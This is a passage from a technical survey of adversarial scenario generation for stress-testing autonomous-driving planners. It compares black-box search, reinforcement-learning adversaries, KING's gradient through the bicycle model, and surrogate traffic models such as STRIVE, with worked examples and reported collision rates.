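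Bandit-TD tries to waste fewer queries by carrying its estimate of the gradient from one step to the next. It shifts the estimate in a random direction and in the opposite direction, tests a small move along each of the two results, and adjusts the estimate towards the better one. This helps if the gradient changes slowly between steps. In the KING experiments, one iteration with four agents took 5.02 seconds, so the three-minute budget allowed about 36 iterations.

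AdvSim's feasible set also makes gradients harder to estimate. Each proposal is replaced by the nearest trajectory in that set, so two slightly different proposals often become the same trajectory and get the same score. The score is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. A small perturbation would usually give a gradient estimate of zero, and a large one averages over several jumps. Wang and colleagues attribute the gradient estimators' weaker results to an uneven score. Bayesian optimisation performs better because it doesn't need the gradient at any point.

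### What AdvSim found

Wang and colleagues attacked four driving systems by using Bayesian optimisation to change one car's motion in each scene. IL predicts the ego vehicle's path directly from LiDAR and map features. NMP learns a map that scores how undesirable each position would be. PLT has separate detection, forecasting and planning stages, and P3 plans around a forecast of which areas other road users will occupy. The table gives the share of the 409 validation scenes in which the planned trajectory led to a collision.

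| System | Within 5 s, original | Within 5 s, adversarial | Within 3 s, original | Within 3 s, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 20.4% | 25.2% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Average | 13.9% | 32.8% | 2.6% | 8.1% |

The paper's text describes the average five-second rate as over 200% higher than on the original scenes, but its numbers give an increase of 136%, to 2.4 times the original rate.

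All of these figures come from open-loop tests. According to the three-second columns, about three quarters of the collisions in the adversarial scenes happen after the third second. By then, the rule-based planner that Rempe and colleagues attacked, which replans five times a second, would have made about 15 new plans. Even in the original scenes, without an attack, the planners crash in 13.9% of clips, mostly in the last two seconds. Wang and colleagues chose clips with a lot of interaction, but a real car that crashed in one out of seven such situations would be undrivable, so many of these collisions must come from following a five-second plan without updating it.

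One published example shows another effect of open-loop testing. P3 changes lane to avoid a reversing bus, and a car hits it from behind. The other cars follow trajectories fixed in advance, so the car behind could not brake. P3 may have cut in too closely, but this test cannot separate that fault from the other car's failure to react.

The scenarios are still useful as situations to examine. The recorded human path is collision-free in all of them, so the planner had a safe option. NMP's collision rate nearly tripled while IL's rose by less than five percentage points, which suggests that the search found something specific to NMP. To establish that this is a fault in closed-loop driving, the tester would have to rerun the same scenes and let the planner react.

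The collision rate against P3 fell once the attack used more than two cars, but other measures of the planner's performance kept getting worse. With five cars instead of one, its plan ended 7.86 metres from the human driver's position instead of 6.63, and its forecasts of where other road users would be became much less accurate. Each extra car also adds a full set of search variables, so the same number of queries covers less of the search space.

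### Searching with only a yes or no

AdvSim's algorithms would struggle with pass-or-fail feedback. *DTP-Attack* avoids this by starting from a success and working backwards.

The method attacks trajectory predictors by sampling random changes to a car's recent path until one fools the predictor, for example into forecasting a lane change by a car that is going straight. It then tries to shrink the change without losing the effect. Each round takes a sideways step, which alters the path while keeping it about equally far from the original, and then a forward step, which brings it closer to the original. After each step, the algorithm checks only whether the path still fools the predictor. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries again with a smaller step.

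In one example, the attack reduced the difference from the original path, as measured by the paper's error figure, from 9.48 to 1.20 in the first 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007, about twice the 1,000-query limit in the main experiments. In the main experiments, the attack made predictors misjudge the car's intended manoeuvre in 76% to 81% of cases, or 41% for a predictor that also used map information. The average forecasting error rose to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its original level.

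The optimiser in *DTP-Attack* uses only a yes-or-no answer, but the tester needs a numerical error to produce that answer. The tester compares the predicted trajectory with the car's true future path, measures the error in metres, and checks whether it exceeds a threshold, such as two metres sideways. Anyone who can measure this error could also use it as a score for any of AdvSim's algorithms. An attacker watching a real car from outside would see neither the forecast nor the error. *DTP-Attack* also argues that score-based methods cannot make a predictor misjudge a manoeuvre, but this is hard to accept because its own sideways error is a score that such a method could maximise.

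With a planner, the yes-or-no answer could be whether the ego vehicle crashed. The method would then need a crash to start from, and finding the first crash is usually the hard part, so the method would be more useful as a second stage. Given a violent cut-in that causes a crash, it could look for the mildest version that still causes one. A thousand rollouts at KING's speed would take about 25 minutes.

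### Adversaries that learn to react

In AdvSim and KING, the optimiser fixes the other car's controls before each rollout. Reinforcement learning can instead train a policy, a rule that chooses the car's next action from the current situation. The cut-in car can then wait for the ego vehicle to speed up before moving over. Training takes many rollouts, but a trained policy can sometimes attack the planner in a new scene without a new search.

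Much of the early work used adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system, treating the system as a black box. A variant of the method searches for situations in which one system fails and another does not.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controls each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. At every step before a collision, it receives the reward

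$$R = -\log(1 + M),$$

where $M$ measures how unusual the chosen action is. A pedestrian who walks straight on costs the adversary almost nothing, and one who suddenly sprints costs it more. If the rollout ends without a collision, the adversary loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The best strategy is therefore to cause a collision with the least unusual behaviour possible.

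Koren and colleagues compared a deep reinforcement learning solver with tree search, which builds a tree of action sequences and explores the promising branches further. The learning solver found more probable collisions in all three test scenarios. They also report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but their results support this in only two scenarios. In the other, it took 800,000 steps against 1.85 million for tree search, or 43%. They also calculated the tree search figures by multiplying the average for one run by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. Even the learning solver's 800,000 steps amount to at least 8,000 rollouts if each lasts up to 100 steps.

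Tree search identifies a situation by the random seeds that led to it and doesn't use the simulator's state, while the learned policy takes the relative positions and speeds of the car and pedestrians as input. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, objected that a solver that reads internal state no longer treats the system as a black box. This makes little difference to how much access to the planner is needed, because the simulator can supply positions and speeds even when the planner's internals are hidden. They also objected that the solver had to start again for every set of starting conditions, which was a bigger practical problem.

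In two of the three scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision. The third exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to produce unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, they found a wider range of failures.

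Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, put a test of fairness directly into the reward. Their adversary is one car on a two-lane highway, and it earns a bonus of 30 only if it causes a valid collision. To count as valid, the collision must not follow a cut-in or braking manoeuvre that began inside a safe distance, or come from the adversary running into the ego vehicle from behind. For a car ahead in the same lane, the safe distance works out as

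$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\,\tau + d_{\min},$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the ego vehicle behind and $v_l$ that of the car in front. Both cars can brake at $b = 5$ metres per second squared, the reaction time $\tau$ is 0.2 seconds, and $d_{\min}$ is 5 metres. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, the cut-in must begin at least 8 metres ahead. If the other car has slowed to 12, the distance rises to about 16 metres. Eight metres is only about half a second of driving at that speed, so a "valid" cut-in can still be very aggressive.

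Humeniuk and colleagues train the adversary, then replay its successful action sequences while a genetic algorithm varies the starting positions, speeds, headings and lanes. With the same total budget, this method found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. About 200 distinct failures per tested controller fell into around 12 patterns.

The comparison also suggests that the reward mattered more than the adversary's ability to react. A genetic algorithm that fixed the adversary's actions in advance found more valid failures than an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewarded every collision equally. The learned adversary did better than the fixed sequences only when it received the validity bonus. However, the ego vehicles were small learned controllers that chose among simple manoeuvres in a two-dimensional simulator, so the failure counts are weak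 evidence of how often a trajectory-based planner would fail.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, attack a planner of that kind on the nuPlan benchmark. They train the traffic model that predicts the other vehicles for the planner so that it can make any car either drive normally or attack. The planner stays fixed during this training. The attackers learn to lower each rollout's utility, which rewards the ego vehicle for progress and penalises it for collisions and leaving the road.

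With several attackers, the tester must work out which of them caused the damage. Nie and colleagues do this by switching one attacker back to normal driving and running the scene again. Suppose the planner's utility is 10 when nobody attacks, 7 when only car A attacks, 8 when only car B attacks, and 2 when both do. Without A's attack, the utility would be 8 instead of 2, so A gets a credit of 6. Without B's attack, it would be 7, so B gets a credit of 5. Each car also gets a share of the credit for the joint effect, which is the drop of 8 from 10 to 2.

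The method adds a second attacker only when a learned classifier predicts that it will lower the utility further. This addresses the problem Wang and colleagues had when they added cars whether or not the extra cars helped the attack. The method requires more access than AdvSim, because the tester needs the planner's companion traffic model as well as the planner's behaviour in rollouts.

### Using the planner's code to choose tests

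A tester with the source code can use it to direct a search without computing gradients. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system whose planner is largely hand-written. Apollo sorts each traffic situation into one of 14 types, such as following a lane or turning left at traffic lights, and runs different code for each type. By reading the code, Kim and colleagues found 80 possible transitions between these types, including staying in the same type. They could test 30 of these transitions in their simulator.

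They combined these transitions with 32 behaviours for one other car, such as cutting in from the front left while braking, to get 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied the other car's position, manoeuvre and initial speed. Its score combined the average distance between the cars with how far the ego vehicle strayed from its lane's centre and direction. The search is therefore black-box, but the choice of starting scenarios depends on the planner's internals.

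The 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes. In at least 407 of them, the car got stuck or failed to complete its task, for example by not stopping when told to make an emergency stop. A search that scored only collisions would not have been guided toward these non-collision failures.

Access to the code also let Kim and colleagues explain the failures. In one case, the ego vehicle needed to change lanes before a turn but never did. Apollo allows a lane change only if the lanes' centres are within a certain distance of each other, which came to 3.8 metres on this map. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner rejected the change without notifying anyone. In another case, the car detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead and could have stopped in 6.5 metres, but hit it because the software that smooths the trajectory prevented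 full braking. The team patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared in later tests.

Replacing the starting scenarios derived from code analysis with random ones reduced the number of distinct faults found in nine hours by 30%. Removing the genetic algorithm instead had the same effect. With both changes, the search found four faults, 40% as many as the full method.

The tests ran 83.63% of the functions and covered 63.22% of the decision outcomes in the parts of the planner that Kim and colleagues measured. These figures leave out code that only untested scenarios or different settings would reach, so coverage of the whole planner is lower. Code coverage suits hand-written planners much better than neural ones. A neural network runs largely the same code for an empty road as for a dangerous cut-in, so a tester could cover nearly all of it without finding a failure.

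## Gradients through the motion model and through the planner

KING gets its gradient from a single rollout by backpropagating the cost through the bicycle model but not through the planner. It therefore works on planners that the tester cannot differentiate, but the gradient has an error that depends on how well the planner reacts.

### How KING changes the scene

Hanselmann and colleagues begin each iteration with a closed-loop rollout. In the first rollout, the adversarial agents follow the rule-based driver's commands. The planner outputs four points for the ego vehicle. One controller steers towards the midpoint of the first two points, and another sets the throttle from the distance between them.

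If the ego vehicle hits an adversarial agent, the search has succeeded and stops. Otherwise, KING backpropagates the cost, which gives a derivative $g$ for every command of every adversarial agent.

The Adam optimiser then updates the commands. For each command $a$, it keeps a running average $m$ of the derivative and a running average $r$ of the derivative's square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad r \leftarrow \beta_2 r + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,\qquad a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{r}}$$

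Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to the denominator. Hanselmann and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.005 and $\beta_1$ to 0.8. They set $\beta_2$ to 0.999 for one adversarial agent and 0.99 for two or four.

Dividing by $\sqrt{r}$ cancels the overall size of the derivative, so a command whose derivative is always 100 moves as far in each iteration as one whose derivative is always 0.01. Throttle and steering run from −1 to 1, and a command moves by about 0.005 per iteration as long as its derivative keeps the same sign. The budget of 180 GPU-seconds per route allows about 89 iterations with four agents, which can shift a command by roughly 0.45.

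After each update, KING runs the planner again in the changed scene, so it needs one query per iteration.

### Direct and indirect paths

Take a scene with one adversarial agent. Write $s^1_t$ for its state and $a^1_t$ for its commands, and $s^0_t$ for the state of the ego vehicle. Let $R$ be the function that draws the observation, and let $\pi$ be the planner together with its controllers. The two cars then move according to

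$$s^1_{t+1} = \kappa(s^1_t, a^1_t), \qquad s^0_{t+1} = \kappa\big(s^0_t,\ \pi(R(s^0_t, s^1_t))\big).$$

The cost $C$ depends on the states of both cars. A change to the command $a^1_t$ can affect it at any later step $j$, so the total derivative is

$$\frac{dC}{da^1_t} = \underbrace{\sum_{j>t}\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^1_j}\,\frac{ds^1_j}{da^1_t}}_{\text{direct path}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>t}\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^0_j}\,\frac{ds^0_j}{da^1_t}}_{\text{indirect path}}.$$

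The direct path is the gradient through the adversarial agent's own motion. The indirect path is the gradient through the planner's reaction to that motion. To compute the indirect path, the tester has to differentiate the ego vehicle's equation of motion at every step:

$$\frac{ds^0_{j+1}}{da^1_t} = \left(\frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial s^0} + \frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial a^0}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\frac{\partial R}{\partial s^0}\right)\frac{ds^0_j}{da^1_t} \;+\; \frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial a^0}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\frac{\partial R}{\partial s^1}\,\frac{ds^1_j}{da^1_t}$$

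Here $a^0$ is the ego vehicle's command and $o$ is its observation. The adversarial agent's movement first affects the ego vehicle in the last term. This term contains the derivatives of the planner and the renderer, so a tester who lacks either derivative cannot compute the indirect path.

KING sets $ds^0_j/da^1_t$ to zero, which removes the second sum, so each update treats the ego vehicle's trajectory as fixed. The next rollout then produces a new trajectory.

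### Braking in front of a planner that also brakes

A constructed example shows how much this can matter. The adversarial agent drives ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane, and the optimiser wants to close the gap between them. Suppose that it adds 1 metre per second squared of braking at each of eight quarter-second steps. The lead car's speed falls by 0.25 metres per second at each step, so after two seconds it is

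$$0.25 \times 0.25 \times (0+1+2+\dots+7) = 1.75\ \text{metres}$$

further back than it would have been. If the ego vehicle does not react, the gap shrinks by 1.75 metres. If the ego vehicle falls back by $k$ metres for every metre that the lead car falls back, the gap shrinks by only $1.75(1-k)$ metres. The direct path gives 1.75 in every case.

| $k$ | Change in the gap according to the direct path | True change in the gap |
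|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.75 m | −1.75 m |
| 0.4 | −1.75 m | −1.05 m |
| 0.8 | −1.75 m | −0.35 m |
| 1.0 | −1.75 m | 0 |
| 1.2 | −1.75 m | +0.35 m |

For values of $k$ below 1, the direct path has the right sign but exaggerates the effect. Adam takes the same step with either version if the gap is the only term in the cost and $k$ is the same for every command, because the factor $1-k$ cancels when Adam divides by the size of the gradient. But KING's cost also penalizes leaving the road and collisions between adversarial agents. At $k = 0.8$, the direct path gives the gap five times too much weight relative to those penalties.

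At $k = 1$, braking harder has no effect, so the true gradient for braking is zero. An optimiser that used this gradient would change other commands instead, for example to steer into the ego vehicle's lane from the side, but KING would keep increasing the braking. When $k > 1$, each update makes the gap larger. Rerunning the planner does not correct the error, because Adam doesn't compare the costs of successive rollouts and the next direct gradient again points towards more braking.

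Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect path matters more as planners become more robust to attack. The example supports this, because a planner that keeps its distance well has a $k$ close to 1.

A real planner's $k$ changes over time. Suppose that the ego vehicle copies the lead car's extra braking exactly, but one second late. After two seconds the ego vehicle has fallen back 0.375 metres and the lead car 1.75 metres, so $k$ is 0.21. After four seconds the distances are 4.1 and 7.5 metres and $k$ is 0.55, and after eight seconds $k$ is 0.76. The direct path is therefore a good approximation for a sudden manoeuvre just before a crash, but a poor one for a slow build-up. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) describes a similar problem in neural networks trained through repeated simulation steps, where cutting part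 of the gradient causes an error that grows with the square of the number of steps. In chaotic systems, however, the full gradient explodes over long rollouts.

### Both paths tested on AIM-BEV

Hanselmann and colleagues compared the two versions on AIM-BEV. They ran 80 routes with one, two and four adversarial agents, and gave each version the same computing time.

| Adversarial agents | Success, direct path only | Success, both paths | Seconds per iteration, direct path only | Seconds per iteration, both paths |
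|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.25% | 78.75% | 1.78 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 82.50% | 72.50% | 1.88 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 78.75% | 76.25% | 2.03 | 3.40 |
| Overall | 82.50% | 75.83% | 1.90 | 3.27 |

The overall difference is 16 of 240 searches. Most of it probably comes from speed, since the budget allows about 95 iterations with the direct path alone and 55 with both paths. In a preliminary run with a longer budget, Hanselmann and colleagues found similar success rates for the two versions after the same number of iterations.

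This doesn't show that the planner's reaction is unimportant, because gradient clipping alone may explain why the two versions behaved alike. The gradients exploded when Hanselmann and colleagues included the indirect path, so they clipped the part that passes through the bird's-eye grid to a maximum norm of 0.05. This may have shrunk the indirect path's contribution to almost nothing. Clipping also can't correct a gradient that points the wrong way. *PIPPS* (2019), a paper on learning controllers with a predictive model, argues that in chaotic systems clipping prevents large steps but doesn't help once the gradients have become random.

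AIM-BEV was also easy to crash. With the direct path, the search had found collisions in half of the scenarios after an average of 7.8 seconds, or about four iterations. By then, Adam had changed each command by only about 0.02 on its scale from −1 to 1. A planner that crashes after such small changes is unlikely to have a $k$ near 1, so the experiment did not test the case in which the indirect path should matter most.

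Hanselmann and colleagues also tried methods that use second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes and can shorten a search. Newton's method took 81 seconds per iteration with one agent and 317 with four, so with four agents the budget ran out before the first step. L-BFGS, which approximates the second derivatives from successive gradients, took 9.3 seconds per iteration because each iteration needs up to five complete rollouts. It succeeded in 65% of the four-agent scenarios, compared with 78.75% for Adam. It also got stuck more easily in local minima, where no small change improves the scene but a larger one would.

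The direct path also works on TransFuser, where the indirect path is unavailable. With four agents in the scene, Hanselmann and colleagues caused TransFuser to collide in at least 80% of scenarios.

### Where a planner has no useful derivative

AIM-BEV needed several changes before gradients could pass through it. If each cell of its bird's-eye grid were either occupied or empty, a very small movement of a car would change no cell, and the derivative would be zero. The differentiable drawing routine therefore changes cell values gradually as a car moves. Hanselmann and colleagues also replaced hard limits in the controllers with smooth curves. The published algorithm still switches between two braking formulas at a planned speed of 0.6 metres per second. The braking command can jump at that speed, and the derivative on either side does not include the jump.

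Differentiating through photorealistic video is much harder than differentiating through a grid. Seyam and colleagues estimate that even a gradient-free search for 50 attacks with the real planner would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours of rendering. A gradient-based search would also have to backpropagate through the video generator at every step.

For planners that choose among candidate trajectories, a tester can replace the choice with a weighted average, as Bouzidi and colleagues do, but this has drawbacks. Suppose that a planner can either keep its speed of 15 metres per second or slow to 10, and let $z$ be the score for slowing down minus the score for keeping speed. The real planner switches from 15 to 10 when $z$ becomes positive, while the weighted average is

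$$v_{\text{plan}} = 15 - \frac{5}{1+e^{-z/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how soft the choice is. At $z=0$ and $\tau = 1$, the planned speed changes by 1.25 metres per second for each unit of $z$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the formula is closer to the real planner, but the slope at the switch is ten times steeper. At $z=1$ it is only about 0.002, so an optimiser that starts there gets almost no guidance.

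Softening the choice between candidates more gives smoother gradients, but for a planner that behaves differently from the real one. At the point where the real planner switches candidates, the average is 12.5 metres per second, a speed it would never choose. If one candidate passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average drives straight into it. Seyam and colleagues soften the choice in DiffusionDrive to make their surrogate differentiable, so they compute gradients for a slightly different planner from the one they are attacking.

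The simulator can also block gradients. Waymax, a driving simulator that replays recorded traffic, has a differentiable motion model, but its checks for collisions and for leaving the road return only true or false. In *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation*, Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict the results of those checks and used the network's gradients instead. They wanted to keep the ego vehicle safe, but an attacker would face the same obstacle. The gradients reduced the collision rate only from 13.8% to 13.5% when they optimised one imagined future for each decision, and from 6.2% to 5.1% when they optimised four.

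Gradients helped much more when the cost was the distance to the path of the recorded human driver. The car's average distance from that path fell from 2.98 metres to 0.46. The comparison favours the distance cost, because that cost gives the optimiser the correct answer to aim for. Still, it supports KING's choice to optimise distances, which change smoothly, instead of the yes-or-no collision check.

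### When an exact gradient misleads

The product of many derivatives can be useless even if every part of the simulation is differentiable. The direct path mostly avoids this problem. In the bicycle model, speed affects heading and position, and heading affects position, but position affects neither speed nor heading. The effect of one command therefore grows no faster than the square of the elapsed time.

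The indirect path contains a feedback loop in which the ego vehicle's position changes its observation, the observation changes its commands, and the commands change its position again. Over 80 passes through the loop, a small difference grows about 2,000-fold if each pass enlarges it by 10%, and shrinks to about 0.02% of its original size if each pass reduces it by 10%. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) describes the explosive case, which comes from chaotic dynamics, as a common failure in recurrent neural networks and physics simulations. The survey *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a simulator's gradient is correct from whether it helps an optimiser.

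Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analysed the problem in terms of bias and variance. They add random noise $w$ to the variables $\theta$ and minimise the average cost, $F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f(\theta + w)]$. The noise smooths out small bumps and jumps in $f$. There are two ways to estimate the gradient of $F$ from $N$ noisy samples:

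$$\hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(\theta + w_i), \qquad \hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(\theta + w_i) - f(\theta)}{\sigma^2}\, w_i$$

The estimate $\hat g_1$ averages exact derivatives, while $\hat g_0$ is a one-sided version of the NES estimate and uses only scores. Both are unbiased if $f$ is smooth, and $\hat g_1$ usually has lower variance.

Suppose that $f$ is 1 if the ego vehicle crashes and 0 if it doesn't, and that it crashes whenever the other car cuts in closer than some critical distance. If the cut-in is set at exactly that distance and noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre is added, half of the samples crash. Moving the cut-in one centimetre closer raises the crash rate by about 0.4 percentage points. But the derivative of $f$ is zero for every sample, so $\hat g_1$ is zero every time and its variance gives no sign of the error. The estimate $\hat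 g_0$ compares the samples that crashed with those that didn't, and its average is the correct slope.

Smoothing the jump slightly doesn't solve this. If the cost rises from 0 to 1 over one centimetre, its derivative is 100 per metre inside that centimetre and zero elsewhere. The average of $\hat g_1$ is now correct, but only about 0.4% of samples land on the slope. A batch of 100 has none there about two thirds of the time, and the estimate is then zero again with no visible spread. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". The variance of $\hat g_1$ also rises as the ramp gets narrower, whereas their bound on the variance of $\hat g_0$ does not depend on how steep the cost is.

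Their experiments agree with the analysis. They optimised the force on one block so that it pushed another block to a target. Exact derivatives worked better when they modelled the contact as a soft spring, but score-based estimates worked better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. For a double pendulum, a standard example of a chaotic system, the exact derivatives had higher variance than the score-based estimates once the simulation was long enough.

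Hitting and sliding cause most of the jumps in these examples. A KING rollout ends at the first collision, so the jumps that matter there come from the planner, for example when it switches from keeping its speed to braking. The direct path contains no derivative of the planner, so such a switch cannot make its gradient explode or vanish. This path gives a biased gradient estimate with little noise, and the bias may be worth accepting when the alternative is a gradient that needs clipping.

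Suh and colleagues propose a compromise, $\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0$. Without further safeguards, $\alpha$ depends on the measured variances:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{Var}[\hat g_0]}{\text{Var}[\hat g_0] + \text{Var}[\hat g_1]}$$

If the exact derivatives vary four times as much as the score-based estimates, they get a weight of 0.2. This rule fails in the crash example, where $\hat g_1$ has a measured variance of zero and would get all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore lower $\alpha$ when the two estimates disagree by more than a set amount.

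It is unclear how often this safeguard matters. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed that empirical bias exists but found that the safeguard needs many samples and separate tuning for each task. On standard robot-control tasks, they got strong results by weighting the two estimates by their variances at each time step, without checking for jumps. This suggests that noise is the bigger problem in practice, at least for robots. A planner that picks from a list of trajectories may switch more abruptly than the controllers in those tasks.

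### KING on recorded traffic

The direct path has its own faults, which became apparent when *ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) applied KING to real traffic. The study used Waymax with scenes of up to 32 road users from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and trained a version of AIM-BEV to drive in them. KING caused a collision in 48.99% of the originally collision-free scenes, compared with about 80% in the CARLA experiments.

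The recorded traffic is only one possible reason for the drop. Yin and colleagues also used a different learning rate and had to reconstruct the drivable area from road boundaries. Their version of KING may also differ from the original in how it handles gradients, because they computed the exact gradient through Waymax, whereas KING stops the gradient at the planner.

Some of the failures come from the cost function. KING's distance term counts only the closest adversarial agent, so only that agent gets a gradient from it. Each update brings that agent closer, so the optimiser rarely switches to another. In one scene, it kept targeting a stationary car for the whole search, although a car turning at the junction could have caused a more useful crash. In another, the distance term pulled a car that was about to turn right back towards the ego vehicle, because it counts the distance at every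 moment, including after the cars have separated.

In one failure, a car ahead of the ego vehicle swings left and right when it only needs to brake. Suppose that both cars travel at 10 metres per second, and the other car is 20 metres ahead and points 2 degrees to the left. One second later, the ego vehicle is still behind the other car's starting point, so the other car could get closest to it by turning round. The shortest way to turn round is to the left, since the car already points slightly that way, so the gradient pushes the steering further left.

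| Change to the other car | Distance after one second |
|---|---|
| Heading straight ahead | 20.000 m |
| Heading 2° to the left | 19.997 m |
| Heading 4° to the left | 19.988 m |
| Heading 2° to the left, but 1 m/s slower | about 19.0 m |

Turning gains less than a centimetre and braking gains a metre, so plain gradient descent would mostly brake. Adam probably makes the fault worse, because it divides each command's derivative by its usual size and so takes a full-sized step even for the tiny steering derivative. As the turn sharpens, the steering derivative grows and the car swings further away. Real recordings trigger this easily because measured headings are noisy and two cars in the same lane never point in exactly the same direction. Also computing the indirect path would not remove the fault, since it appears here even though the ego vehicle does not react.

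For a car behind the ego vehicle, the steering gradient has the opposite effect. It lines the car up with the ego vehicle's path, and the search usually ends in a rear-end collision that the ego vehicle could hardly have avoided.

Yin and colleagues respond with three rules:

- They cancel the steering update for a car that spends enough of the rollout ahead of the ego vehicle while pointing away from it in the way described above. The car can then only brake or accelerate.
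- They exclude cars that spend most of the original scene in a 45-degree sector behind the ego vehicle.
- They exclude stationary cars.

With these rules, the success rate rose to 60.40%, from 73 to 90 of the 149 collision-free scenes. The rules also remove some realistic dangers, such as a parked car pulling out. In a lane 3.7 metres wide, a car in the next lane falls inside the excluded sector once it is more than about 9 metres behind, so the attack may never include a fast car that overtakes and cuts in. The rules don't change the average distance in the cost, so a car can still get pulled back after it has passed the ego vehicle. The planner was also fairly weak, crashing in 25.5% of the original scenes.

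### Constraints and the order of optimisation

Later methods address the same faults without special rules for each position. In a weighted sum like KING's cost, a large enough gain in danger can outweigh the penalty for driving off the road. Nie, Mei and colleagues (*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, 2025) object that a path through a building is invalid, while a penalty only makes it less desirable. They train a trajectory generator to prefer any path that obeys the map over any path that doesn't, and to weigh danger against realism only among the valid paths. They also complain that earlier optimisation methods produce cars that spin on the spot. KING's bicycle model prevents this.

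*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls which car's trajectory each gradient may change. The method generates trajectories for both the attacker and the ego vehicle, so that each scene includes a safe response. If an optimiser changes both trajectories at once, the term that keeps the ego vehicle safe also pushes the attacker away and cancels the attack. If the attacker can adapt to the ego vehicle's response, its trajectory shifts to follow that response. In one example, the attacker cuts in and brakes to a standstill, and an ego vehicle that kept to its original path would hit it, although the scenario called only for an unsafe gap.

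To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues let each requirement change only one designated road user. They optimise the attacker against the ego vehicle's original path, hold the attacker fixed, and then compute a response that begins only after the attack is visible. With one set of parameters, this method produced a share of valid scenarios 14 percentage points higher than a weighted cost tuned separately for each scenario type.

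KING also treats the ego vehicle's path as fixed, but only for one update at a time. Zeng and colleagues keep it fixed for the whole attack, which amounts to setting $k$ to zero. This fits their aim, because they define an attack as a danger to a driver who has not yet reacted. It also means the attack does not depend on how a particular planner responds, so it does not search for that planner's weaknesses.

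By contrast, Seyam and colleagues include the planner's reaction in the gradient. They optimise the attacker's acceleration and steering by backpropagating through both the bicycle model and their copy of the planner's final stage, which produces a new plan at several moments along the attacker's path. Each attack takes 40 Adam steps, none of which requires rendering video.

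## Differentiable stand-ins for the planner

A surrogate lets the tester compute a gradient through the ego vehicle's reaction even when the planner has no usable derivative. The attack works only to the extent that the surrogate reacts like the planner.

### STRIVE's traffic model

STRIVE starts with eight-second clips from the nuScenes dataset, with a position every half second. It leaves the first two seconds of each clip unchanged and rewrites the other six using a network called a conditional variational autoencoder, which here learns to turn lists of random numbers into realistic continuations of a given traffic scene on a given map.

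Each vehicle has a latent vector $z$ of 32 numbers. The network's prior takes the vehicles' past motion and the surrounding map and outputs a bell curve for each number. Values near the middle of the curves produce ordinary driving. Its decoder turns the latent vectors into motion in half-second steps. At each step, it passes information between the vehicles, outputs a forward and a turning acceleration for each, and feeds these to the bicycle model to get the next positions. Even an improbable latent vector therefore produces a path without sideways slides or jumps.

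During training, an encoder maps the vehicles' recorded future motion to latent vectors. The training loss trains the decoder to reproduce that motion from these vectors, and keeps the vectors close to what the prior predicts without access to the future. It also penalises collisions and leaving the road.

Using 32 latent variables gives every manoeuvre a probability, which the optimiser can trade off against danger. It does not make the search smaller, because a car's accelerations over six seconds are only 24 numbers, two for each half-second step.

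### Fitting the ego vehicle's latent vector

The ego vehicle has a latent vector of its own, $z^{\text{plan}}$, so the decoder also outputs an ego trajectory $\hat{Y}^{\text{plan}}$. This trajectory stands in for the planner. To keep it close to the trajectory $Y^{\text{plan}}$ that the real planner drives, Rempe and colleagues adjust $z^{\text{plan}}$ to minimise

$$\big\|\hat{Y}^{\text{plan}} - Y^{\text{plan}}\big\|^2 - \alpha \log p(z^{\text{plan}}),$$

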